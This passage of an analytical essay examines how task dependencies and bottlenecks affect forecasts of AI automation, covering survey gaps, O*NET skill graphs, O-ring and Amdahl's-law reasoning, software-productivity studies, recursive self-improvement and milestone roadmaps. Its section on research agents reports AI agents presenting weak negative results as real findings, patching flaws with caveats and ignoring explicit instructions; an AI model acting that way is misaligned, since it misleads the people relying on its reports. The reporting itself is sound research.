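The order of the questions may also explain the difference. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could do particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last. This may have made them more aware of how much "every" includes. Suppose someone thinks that each of ten difficult jobs has a 90% chance of being automatable by 2050. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten will be automatable by then is only 35%. The same reasoning applies to tasks, but people who answer a question about "every task" without first considering examples may overlook it, in which case the earlier date they give is less carefully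 considered than the date for full automation.

Respondents may also have pictured computer work when they read "task" and physical work, such as plumbing or nursing, when they read "occupation." The definition of HLMI does not exclude physical work, but respondents could easily have forgotten that.

Finally, only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. A war or a long ban on AI research could therefore delay the other forecast but not the HLMI forecast. For this to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to think such a disruption quite likely. Suppose they gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2116 if science continues, and no chance if it doesn't. They would then need to put the chance of disruption at 37.5% to bring the overall chance down to 50%.

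The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation was about 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so it is not an accident of one survey. It is also much larger than the shifts of 10 to 15 years that other changes of wording can produce, according to Sarma and colleagues. The two forecasts are closer at lower probabilities, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

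Researchers could test some of these explanations by asking the same people both questions in random order, and having half of them name a few very difficult tasks before giving a date for HLMI. Until someone does, forecasters shouldn't use the 69 years as an estimate of the time between automating tasks and automating jobs. The answers also date from 2023, so they are weak evidence of what AI researchers expect now.

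### Do advanced skills build on general ones?

O*NET can also show which skills occur together in the same jobs. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues, 2025) uses these co-occurrences to draw a dependency graph of human skills. A roadmap of AI progress could use this graph if the dependencies were reliable and machines acquired skills in the same order as people.

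Hosseinioun and colleagues used O*NET's 2019 data on 968 occupations and 120 skills, here including abilities and areas of knowledge. O*NET rates the level of each skill that an occupation needs from 0 to 7. For example, a lawyer and a paralegal both need to speak well, but a lawyer who argues in court needs a higher level. The researchers converted each rating to a yes or no, with yes for the 29% of pairings of occupation and skill in which the skill was most distinctive of the occupation.

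They then compared two conditional probabilities for each pair of skills. *P*(A|B) is the share of occupations needing B that also need A, and *P*(B|A) is the reverse. If *P*(A|B) was much larger than *P*(B|A), they drew an arrow from A to B and treated A as a prerequisite for B. For instance, most occupations that need programming also need mathematics, but few that need mathematics need programming, so the arrow runs from mathematics to programming.

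The resulting graph has 1,796 arrows between 115 skills. Widely used skills such as reasoning and oral expression are at the top, and specialised ones are further down. Hosseinioun and colleagues call a specialised skill *nested* if it tends to appear in occupations that also need the general skills. To measure this, they randomly reassigned each skill across occupations 5,000 times and checked whether the real pattern was more nested than the random ones. Programming is nested by this measure, but repairing is not.

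Nested skills are associated with higher pay and longer education. But the pay advantage almost disappears among occupations that need similar levels of general skills. In the same comparison, un-nested skills, which at first seem to lower pay, raise it by about as much as nested ones. General skills therefore seem to account for most of the pay difference between nested and un-nested skills.

To see whether careers follow the same pattern, the researchers analysed 20 million résumés containing 70 million job transitions. The main analysis excluded moves within an occupation and jobs that lasted less than a year, because these records included implausibly sudden apparent moves, such as from janitor or model to chief executive. Over the first five job changes, people moved into occupations that required higher levels of general and nested skills. Levels of un-nested skills grew much less or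 declined.

General skills grew fastest early on but kept growing after people had specialised. A negotiator, for example, needs some critical thinking to get the job and more to advance. Hosseinioun and colleagues conclude that the usual picture, in which people finish the basics before moving on to advanced skills, is too simple. This is also a problem for a milestone sequence with one entry for "critical thinking", because different levels of the skill belong at different points.

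### Why the commoner skill always comes first

The arrows themselves are weaker evidence than the careers. By the definition of conditional probability,

*P*(A|B) = *P*(A and B) / *P*(B)

*P*(B|A) = *P*(A and B) / *P*(A)

and dividing the first by the second gives

*P*(A|B) / *P*(B|A) = *P*(A) / *P*(B).

The number of occupations that need both skills cancels out, so the comparison always makes the more common skill the prerequisite, whatever the relationship between the two. For example, if 400 out of 1,000 occupations need skill A and 100 need skill B, the comparison makes A the prerequisite for B.

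| Occupations needing both | Share of B's occupations that need A | Share of A's occupations that need B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the skills tend to occur apart) | 10% | 2.5% | 4 |
| 40 (the skills are independent) | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| 90 (the skills tend to occur together) | 90% | 22.5% | 4 |

*Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (2024), an earlier version of the study, incorrectly stated that the two conditional probabilities are equal when skills are independent. A referee noted the mistake in the published reviews of *Skill Dependencies Uncover Nested Human Capital*, and the final paper omits the claim.

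The published method does remove independent pairs, using a separate test. According to the supplement to *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, two skills must occur together far more often than chance would predict, by at least 4.75 standard deviations. In the example, chance predicts 40 shared occupations with a standard deviation of

√(40 × 0.9 × 600/999) ≈ 4.65

so the skills need at least 63 occupations in common. The independent pair fails this test, and the pair with 90 passes easily. The method also requires a minimum difference between the two conditional probabilities, which removes pairs of skills that are about equally common.

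These filters make it likely that an arrow connects skills with a real association, but neither affects which way the arrow points. Every arrow runs from a more common skill to a rarer one. For example, near vision is the most widespread O*NET skill in this analysis, needed in 703 occupations, so any arrow involving it must start from it. The method therefore can't show that a common skill depends on a rare one, or that two skills support each other. It also can't produce a cycle, so the graph would be a partial order even if the real dependencies were circular.

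An arrow from A to B shows that jobs needing B usually need A as well. A may be a prerequisite for B, or the two requirements may have a common cause. Office jobs, for example, may require both English and programming because of the kind of work they involve, even if neither skill helps people learn the other. Another referee similarly objected that occupational data show which skills people use together, not the order in which they learn them. Hosseinioun and colleagues acknowledge that employers' requirements for senior jobs might produce some of the pattern. They found similar results after leaving out management jobs and social skills, which makes seniority a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out other common causes.

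The résumés could provide a better test, but the more common skill tends to come first there too. Suppose people choose jobs at random, and 40% of jobs need skill A while 10% independently need skill B. Then 36% of jobs need only A, 6% need only B, and 4% need both. Among people who eventually need either skill, 78% will need A first, 13% will need B first, and 9% will need both at once. A forecaster could easily mistake this pattern for a learning sequence.

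Hosseinioun and colleagues shuffled the order of jobs in the résumés and found that the growth in skills disappeared, so careers have a direction. But this comparison concerns average levels across whole groups of skills. To test a single arrow from A to B, researchers would have to check whether people move from A to B more often than in shuffled careers.

The division into nested and un-nested skills may also obscure a second branch. The referee who noticed the mistake about probabilities suggested that physical skills form a separate, shallower hierarchy, running from visualization through perceptual speed and quality control to equipment selection. The numbers of occupations needing these skills are 415, 317, 216 and 15, so this chain also follows the rule that more common skills come first. Lee, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Unraveling Human Capital Complexity*, likewise found separate communities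 of cognitive and physical skills in O*NET, alongside a general one. Both suggest that skills branch rather than form a single line from general to advanced.

Even a correct account of the order in which people learn skills might be a poor guide to the order in which machines learn them. Hosseinioun and colleagues report that nested skills have a lower risk of automation, based on an index from earlier research. Programming is a nested skill, yet it is among those AI systems have learned fastest. Repairing is un-nested, so it should be at greater risk, but GDPval doesn't test it, because it is manual work.

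## How unfinished tasks limit whole jobs and research

When tasks depend on one another, the share of them that machines can do is a poor measure of how much work the machines save. A bakery owner, for example, can't file a tax return from accounts that are 95% finished. Benchmarks such as GDPval don't account for this, because they score tasks one at a time, as if each were useful by itself. How far the share misstates the work saved depends on how the tasks combine.

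### Three calculations

Suppose closing a company's monthly accounts takes 20 steps, a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct result is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To close the accounts correctly 95% of the time, the system would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Average reliability can be even more misleading when all the failures fall on one step, because a system that always failed at that step and was perfect at the other 19 would also average 95% but would never close the accounts correctly.

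Now suppose the work takes a bookkeeper ten hours, nine for reading and matching documents and one for telephoning suppliers. If a machine did the first nine hours' work instantly, the job would still take an hour, so it would be only ten times as fast. In general, if a machine does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much it can speed up a whole job, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Removing half the working time makes the job twice as fast, removing 90% makes it ten times as fast, and removing 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the last few tasks.

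The third calculation concerns output when a firm can change its mix of inputs. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, a firm that minimises its costs will use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With two equally important inputs *x* and *y*, a standard formula for output is

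*Y* = (½*x*^*ρ* + ½*y*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose a machine multiplies *x*, while *y*, which people supply, stays at 1.

| σ | Output if *x* doubles | If *x* rises tenfold | If *x* is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | No limit |

When σ is zero, output equals the smaller input. Strict requirements in a dependency structure work the same way, since a capability has to wait for the last of its requirements. When σ is between 0 and 1, more machine input raises output, but only up to a ceiling set by the human input, which is then a weak link. Amdahl's law has the same form as the σ = 0.5 case, with the speeds of the two parts as inputs and their shares of the working time as weights.

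### From the O-ring to the whole economy

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the first calculation. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, output depends on the product of every step's quality, so one failed step ruins the whole. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes David Autor's explanation that making one link more reliable also makes it more valuable to improve the others. For example, raising the success rate of telephoning from 80% to 90% adds five correct results in a hundred if matching invoices succeeds half the time, but ten if matching always succeeds. Automating some steps can therefore make the people who do the rest more valuable.

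The model also predicts that good workers will end up working together. Suppose two jobs each have two steps, with a different worker for each step. Two of the workers succeed 90% of the time, and the other two succeed 60% of the time. Pairing like with like gives an average of 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 successful jobs, while mixed pairs give 1.08. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends the model to workers who each do two tasks. It concludes that the mix of skills in an automation trial can depend on whether the trial covers a department, a firm or a whole sector, which is a reason for caution about results from a single company.

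In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that workers can spend the time a machine saves them on their other tasks. Suppose a bookkeeper has six hours for three tasks, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it, reaching 100% at four hours. The quality of the whole job is the product of the three. Two hours on each task gives 50% × 50% × 50%, or 12.5%. If a machine takes over one task and also does it at 50% quality, the bookkeeper can spend three hours on each of the others, and the quality of the job rises to 50% × 75% × 75%, or 28%. Even a machine with a quality of only 30% would raise it to 17%.

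The benefit of automating one task therefore depends on which others are already automated. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together or not at all, even when machines improve gradually. They also find that workers' income can rise when only some tasks are automated. They conclude that exposure indices that add up the automation risk of separate tasks will overstate how many workers machines displace.

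Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea of weak links to key sectors of the US economy. They estimate that, within individual tasks, capital productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. Automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

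Despite this large contribution, Jones and Tonetti don't expect AI to produce an explosion of growth. If machines make one kind of work almost free, most spending goes to work that is still scarce. If software accounted for 2% of the economy's costs and became unlimited, total output would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%, by Amdahl's law. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

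Coey (2026) writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's results suggest output would be 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. They explain in their slides that their analysis also assumes newly automated tasks are, on average, the ones with the highest labour costs. Even a model of the whole economy therefore includes an assumption about the order in which machines take over tasks.

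### Chains of neighbouring tasks

The first calculation looks less discouraging if someone can check the finished work and ask the system to try again. If each step is 95% reliable, the system completes all 20 steps correctly 36% of the time, so it needs 2.8 attempts on average. If each check takes four minutes, checking only the finished work takes about 11 minutes of human time, while checking and repeating each step separately takes about 84 minutes.

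Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build a theory on this saving. They call a run of neighbouring steps that AI performs without interruption a *chain*. A worker checks only the result of the last step, and the AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. The expected human time is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where *t* is the time for prompting the AI and checking the result, and each *q* is the chance of success at one step. Their main example has three steps.

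| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time if AI does it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

A manager who judged each step separately would give the first two to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4. If AI does all three and the worker checks only the last, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. AI should therefore do the second step, even though it usually fails at it and a person could do it faster. Giving that step to a person would break the chain of AI steps, and the first step would then add much more to the total.

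The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a workflow has two steps that are fairly easy for AI, which succeeds at each 70% of the time, and two that are hard. When easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. When the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24, even though the share of steps that AI can do is the same.

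This can make gradual progress look sudden. With these costs, AI becomes worth using on the easy steps once its success rate at each passes 61% if the steps are next to each other, or reaches 75% if they are apart. An improvement from 50% to 60% would change neither workflow, but one from 60% to 65% would automate half the steps in the workflow where the easy steps are adjacent. A forecaster who watched only the share of steps done by AI could mistake the second improvement for a breakthrough.

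Over time, a firm can also redesign its jobs. Dividing work among more people means more handovers, but giving one person more tasks requires a more skilled worker, who is paid a higher wage. Chains reduce the number of separate human tasks, which makes broad jobs easier to fill, but they can also make handovers cheaper. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

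Their calculations assume that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step, that the check catches every failure, and that AI attempts cost nothing. The first assumption isn't essential, because chains still save time if longer ones take a little longer to check. The second is more worrying for bookkeeping, because an incorrect match early in the chain might not show in the final balance, and nobody would have looked at the matches.

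To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined data on which tasks AI can do, data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, and the order of steps in documented business processes. AI performed neighbouring steps together much more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, those whose neighbours were done by AI were more likely to be done by AI themselves. Workflows used less AI when the steps suited to it were more scattered, even when the share of suitable steps was the same. They also used a language model to put the tasks of O*NET occupations in order and got similar results. These are correlations, so some other feature of the workflows could explain part of the pattern.

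### More code, fewer extra releases

Software development is useful for finding weak links because developers record each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

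| Measure | Estimated level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved groups of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the difference to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which means the two are strong complements.

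The gains also shrank before they reached users. The number of new apps rose to varying degrees on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, and changed little on a fourth marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The new apps may have been worse, or users may have had too little time to find and try them. In the second case, users would remain a bottleneck even if software development were perfectly automated.

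Bottlenecks may not explain the whole difference between commits and releases. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. Developers may also put more improvements into each release, which increases their output without increasing the number of releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang could measure quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies use internally. The comparison is good evidence that more code doesn't mean proportionally more finished software, but 30% may understate the gain in useful output.

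### A company that automated its reviews

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that tried to get around its bottleneck. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each completed per month. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, with colleagues whose AI use did not change at that time as a control for wider trends.

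Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, reaching the target in the tenth month. The researchers' main estimate of the increase due to AI is 1.46-fold. Two methods designed for staggered adoption gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The increase doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pull requests, since the typical pull request became larger.

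Pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1, but reviewers increased by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

This is a clear example of a firm redesigning its work so that the slowest step no longer limits the rest. It is less clear whether the new process is as good. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the share of AI-written changes followed by a quick bug fix. But these measures can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. Adopting AI also raised output unevenly, by 44% in newer code repositories and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

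Other projects show signs of less detailed human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code. AI-written changes were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap disappeared after weighting the data by contributor. The decline in detailed review therefore seems to go beyond a reluctance to review AI-written code.

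### Agents with unpublished research questions

Research depends on judgement at several points, so a system can do most of the labour and still produce nothing useful. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer a question and write a publishable paper, with $3,000 of credit for AI models, separate credit for computing, and web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

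The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, similar to the human researchers'. They then tested their ideas on small, handpicked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out faults in the research design, the agents usually added caveats instead of changing the experiment. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the length limit.

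More money would probably not have helped, because both agents spent less than half their credit for AI models. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems when run on one of the questions. Counting only the engineering tasks would have made the agents look close to automating research. But as in the O-ring model, near-perfect engineering couldn't make up for poor judgement about what to test and when to start again.

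Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, bias can't easily explain the whole result, since the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. One accepted paper elsewhere would be weak evidence against this result, because developers can submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. Also, when NeurIPS repeated its review process, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time.

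### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI research is a special case because the models it produces can help with further research. A bottleneck there would slow progress in every other field that depends on better models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots in 2023–2025 to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The GitHub results are a reason not to treat this as an eightfold increase in research.

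In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures. If the work Claude led had made up 26% of working time and now took none, the remaining work would limit the overall speedup to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so its total effect could be larger.

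Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong this feedback has to be. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute. They draw the process as a graph in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. After allowing for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, their condition is

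return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on research have both been tripling each year. The last term is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch index, so the middle term has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

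If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same training compute produces a model about 4.5 points better. But keeping up the pace of improvement then takes twice as much research effort, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. Progress will therefore slow unless the 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort or companies add more people and computers.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers little or no help at the time of the earlier model. By the time of the later one, Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), well below the threshold.

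Self-reports of this kind are probably too high, and faster engineering doesn't speed up all of research, so the true figure may be lower still. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

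Even a loop that passed the threshold could run into a weak link later. Suppose training requires two computing processes and AI can improve only one of them. The total cost can't fall below the cost of the other, so growth speeds up only temporarily. Computing power for experiments could be another limit, because a lab with millions of new ideas would still need to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. AI might also become much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at the broader work that most of the economy needs.

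METR tested AI agents on one easily checked task, training a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, each 1% gain in speed had taken people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions. People had already found 78 successive improvements, so the remaining ones were probably hard to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that several researchers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

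*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. It concludes that the point at which the feedback becomes self-sustaining need not correspond to any particular level of capability, and could come before progress visibly speeds up. An automated coder or researcher may therefore be a useful milestone, but reaching it would not by itself show that the feedback had become self-sustaining.

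### The case against lasting bottlenecks

The strongest disagreement is about how long the remaining tasks will take to automate. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to happen sooner. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, annual economic growth reaches 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Amdahl's law can support either view. Machines that remove 90% of a job's working time make it ten times as fast, while removing 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. We would therefore see slow growth now whether the last tasks are decades or only a few years from being automated.

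Economic incentives may also speed up the automation of the last tasks, because the task that holds up everything else becomes the most valuable one to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models this with machines that improve as they gather data. When tasks are complements, investment flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation eventually covers all of them. When tasks are easy to substitute, investment may instead go to tasks that machines already do well, and automation could stop there. In this model, the complementarity that limits output in the short run therefore helps automation spread. It won't help with tasks where more spending doesn't produce useful data, which may include judging which research questions are worth asking.

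Firms don't have to wait for AI to master every task either. The software company automated most of its reviews within months, and chaining lets AI take over steps it does badly if a person can check the end result. Both approaches work best when errors are easy to spot and correct. In open-ended research, checking an answer can take an expert days, and nobody may notice that the agent chose the wrong experiment until the money is spent. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those agents start to abandon bad experiments without being told to, the bottleneck in research is probably easing.

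## Drawing and testing a map of dependencies

A dependency roadmap needs a list of milestones, a judgement about which milestones depend on which others, and a way to turn the resulting graph into a forecast. Researchers have drawn such maps for well over a decade, but testing whether the maps are right has proved harder.

### Early maps

A technology roadmap typically shows one line of milestones from a known starting point to a goal. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) explain in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* why this format didn't suit a 2009 workshop on AGI in Knoxville, Tennessee. The participants hadn't agreed on a goal, and their approaches assumed different starting points. They therefore modeled theirs on a motorist's road map, which shows towns and many routes between them.

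Their landscape has two axes from developmental psychology. One follows Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's perception and movement to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children learn from other people and from cultural tools such as books. The milestones are seven scenarios at different points on the landscape. In one, a system has to learn video games it has never seen. In another, the Wozniak test, a robot enters a stranger's house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee. Harder scenarios require more advanced development, but there is no fixed route from one scenario to another.

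Adams and colleagues listed 14 areas of competence and deliberately left them unordered. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning often assumed that perception and movement should come before language and inference, while those who favoured logic often started with language. Any single order would have favoured one side. This caution looks wise now that language models have full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, while robots are still at the lowest levels of Wang and Sun's. But because the list doesn't show how the areas depend on each other, forecasters can't use it to work out how a delay in one would affect the others.

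GoodAI's *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016) does put skills in order. GoodAI, a company that wanted to build general AI, planned its research around "partially ordered lists of skills", one for skills that programmers would build in and one for skills the system would learn. GoodAI argued that researchers could not skip to a skill in the middle of the list, because the system would have no earlier skills to build on. By this standard, even chess was unsolved, since a system had to solve it by reusing what it had already learned. The lists fitted into a sequence of five stages, from before anyone writes code to human-level AI, so the plan combined a milestone sequence with a map of dependencies.

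GoodAI reasoned that earlier skills narrow the search for later ones. A child who had to learn to reach an airport from scratch would almost certainly fail, but one who could already walk and open doors would have a chance. GoodAI also raised a good objection to its own plan. We teach children to walk because we don't know how to fly, and a child who always walks may never discover flying, even if flying would be better. Similarly, a map of known routes can miss a shorter one. GoodAI also took the order of its skills mainly from Piaget, so it relied on the doubtful assumption that machines learn in the same order as children.

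A survey that asks for a separate date for each milestone doesn't show how the answers are connected. *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, 2019) brought dependency maps into forecasting by proposing to combine expert judgement with "scenario mapping", a family of techniques. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a dissertation on the same framework, says these techniques can place large numbers of possible future technologies in a directed graph. One of them, the fuzzy cognitive map, gives each arrow a strength, so it can show where one technology would help another as well as where it is strictly necessary.

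### Finding the milestones that support many others

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) turned this idea into a method for early warning. They named their warning signs after the canaries miners took underground to detect bad air. The method starts from an event someone wants to anticipate and has three steps.

1. *Ask experts for milestones.* The questions should stay within each expert's field. A machine learning researcher may not know the path to AGI but does know where current methods fail, and each limitation becomes a milestone when restated as something a system must be able to do.
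2. *Draw the arrows.* Experts from different fields discuss which milestones affect which others, and vote if they can't agree. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. A study can also use a stricter meaning, such as that B needs A.
3. *Pick the canaries.* These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that every route to an important later milestone must pass through.

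The event can be narrow. If the concern is election manipulation, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest asking people who run online campaigns what technical problems still limit them. They might answer that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language researchers could then map the skills a more convincing bot would need, and regulators could monitor the skills that most of the others depend on. The warnings would also give citizens' panels something specific to discuss before the technology was in use.

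Their main example is HLMI, which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that matter for economically relevant tasks. This is much less demanding than the survey definition. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop version of the work, describes interviews with 25 experts. Fourteen worked in machine learning or AI-related computer science, three in philosophy, two each in cognitive psychology and mathematics, and one each in animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The questions included what deep learning would never be able to do.

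The experts' answers produced 34 milestones, including grammar, object permanence and causal reasoning. Some are hard to use on a roadmap, since "conscious perception" has no agreed test and "interpretability" describes how well people can understand a network, not what the network can do. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own terms and acknowledged that several milestones may describe the same problem.

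They then drew the arrows themselves, without the experts, and found three candidate canaries:

- *Variable-binding representations* separate the parts of an input and let a system attach symbols to them and reuse them. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory depend on this ability.
- *Flexible memory* stores knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, reuse and update.
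- *Positing unobservables* means reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as other people's intentions. They suggest that it supports causal reasoning.

The workshop paper explains the arrows from flexible memory in the most detail.

| Capability said to depend on flexible memory | Why |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting old data | The system must retrieve and change what it stored |
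| Learning from changing data, and learning continually | It must revise earlier knowledge as new data arrive |
| Acting where feedback is slow or unclear | It must remember which past actions led to which rewards |
| Reasoning by analogy | It must compare a new case with earlier ones |

These are sensible hypotheses, but the number of arrows is an unreliable measure of importance. Learning from changing data and learning continually are almost the same thing, and merging them would reduce flexible memory's count from five to four without making it less important. Counting direct arrows also undervalues a milestone that supports only one other, even if everything else depends on that one. Counting all downstream milestones would fix the second problem but not the first. The 2020 version, which also drew on 25 interviews, had only two canaries, and positing unobservables was not one of them.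 The choice of canaries therefore seems to depend on how the researchers draw and read the graph as well as on what the experts say.

Cremer and Whittlestone call their graph "far from definitive" and cite an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible. Vague milestones may turn out to have several parts, and a newly discovered dependency could create a new canary. A wrong map could waste attention, but they think an explicit map is still better than the private guesses researchers and policymakers would otherwise use. They favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, since missing a real warning could be worse than monitoring a false one. In a reprint of *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) still say that future work must test the method in practice.

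### Checking the three signs

The interviews are now old enough for a rough check, although the milestones came without pass marks, so another judge could reach different answers.

| Warning sign | Achieved? | Did the dependent capabilities follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-binding representations | Probably in behaviour, unclear internally | Grammar and mathematics did; flexible memory had not by 2025 |
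| Flexible memory | Not by GPT-5 in 2025; unclear since | Long tasks improved anyway |
| Positing unobservables | Partly | Causal reasoning, also partly |

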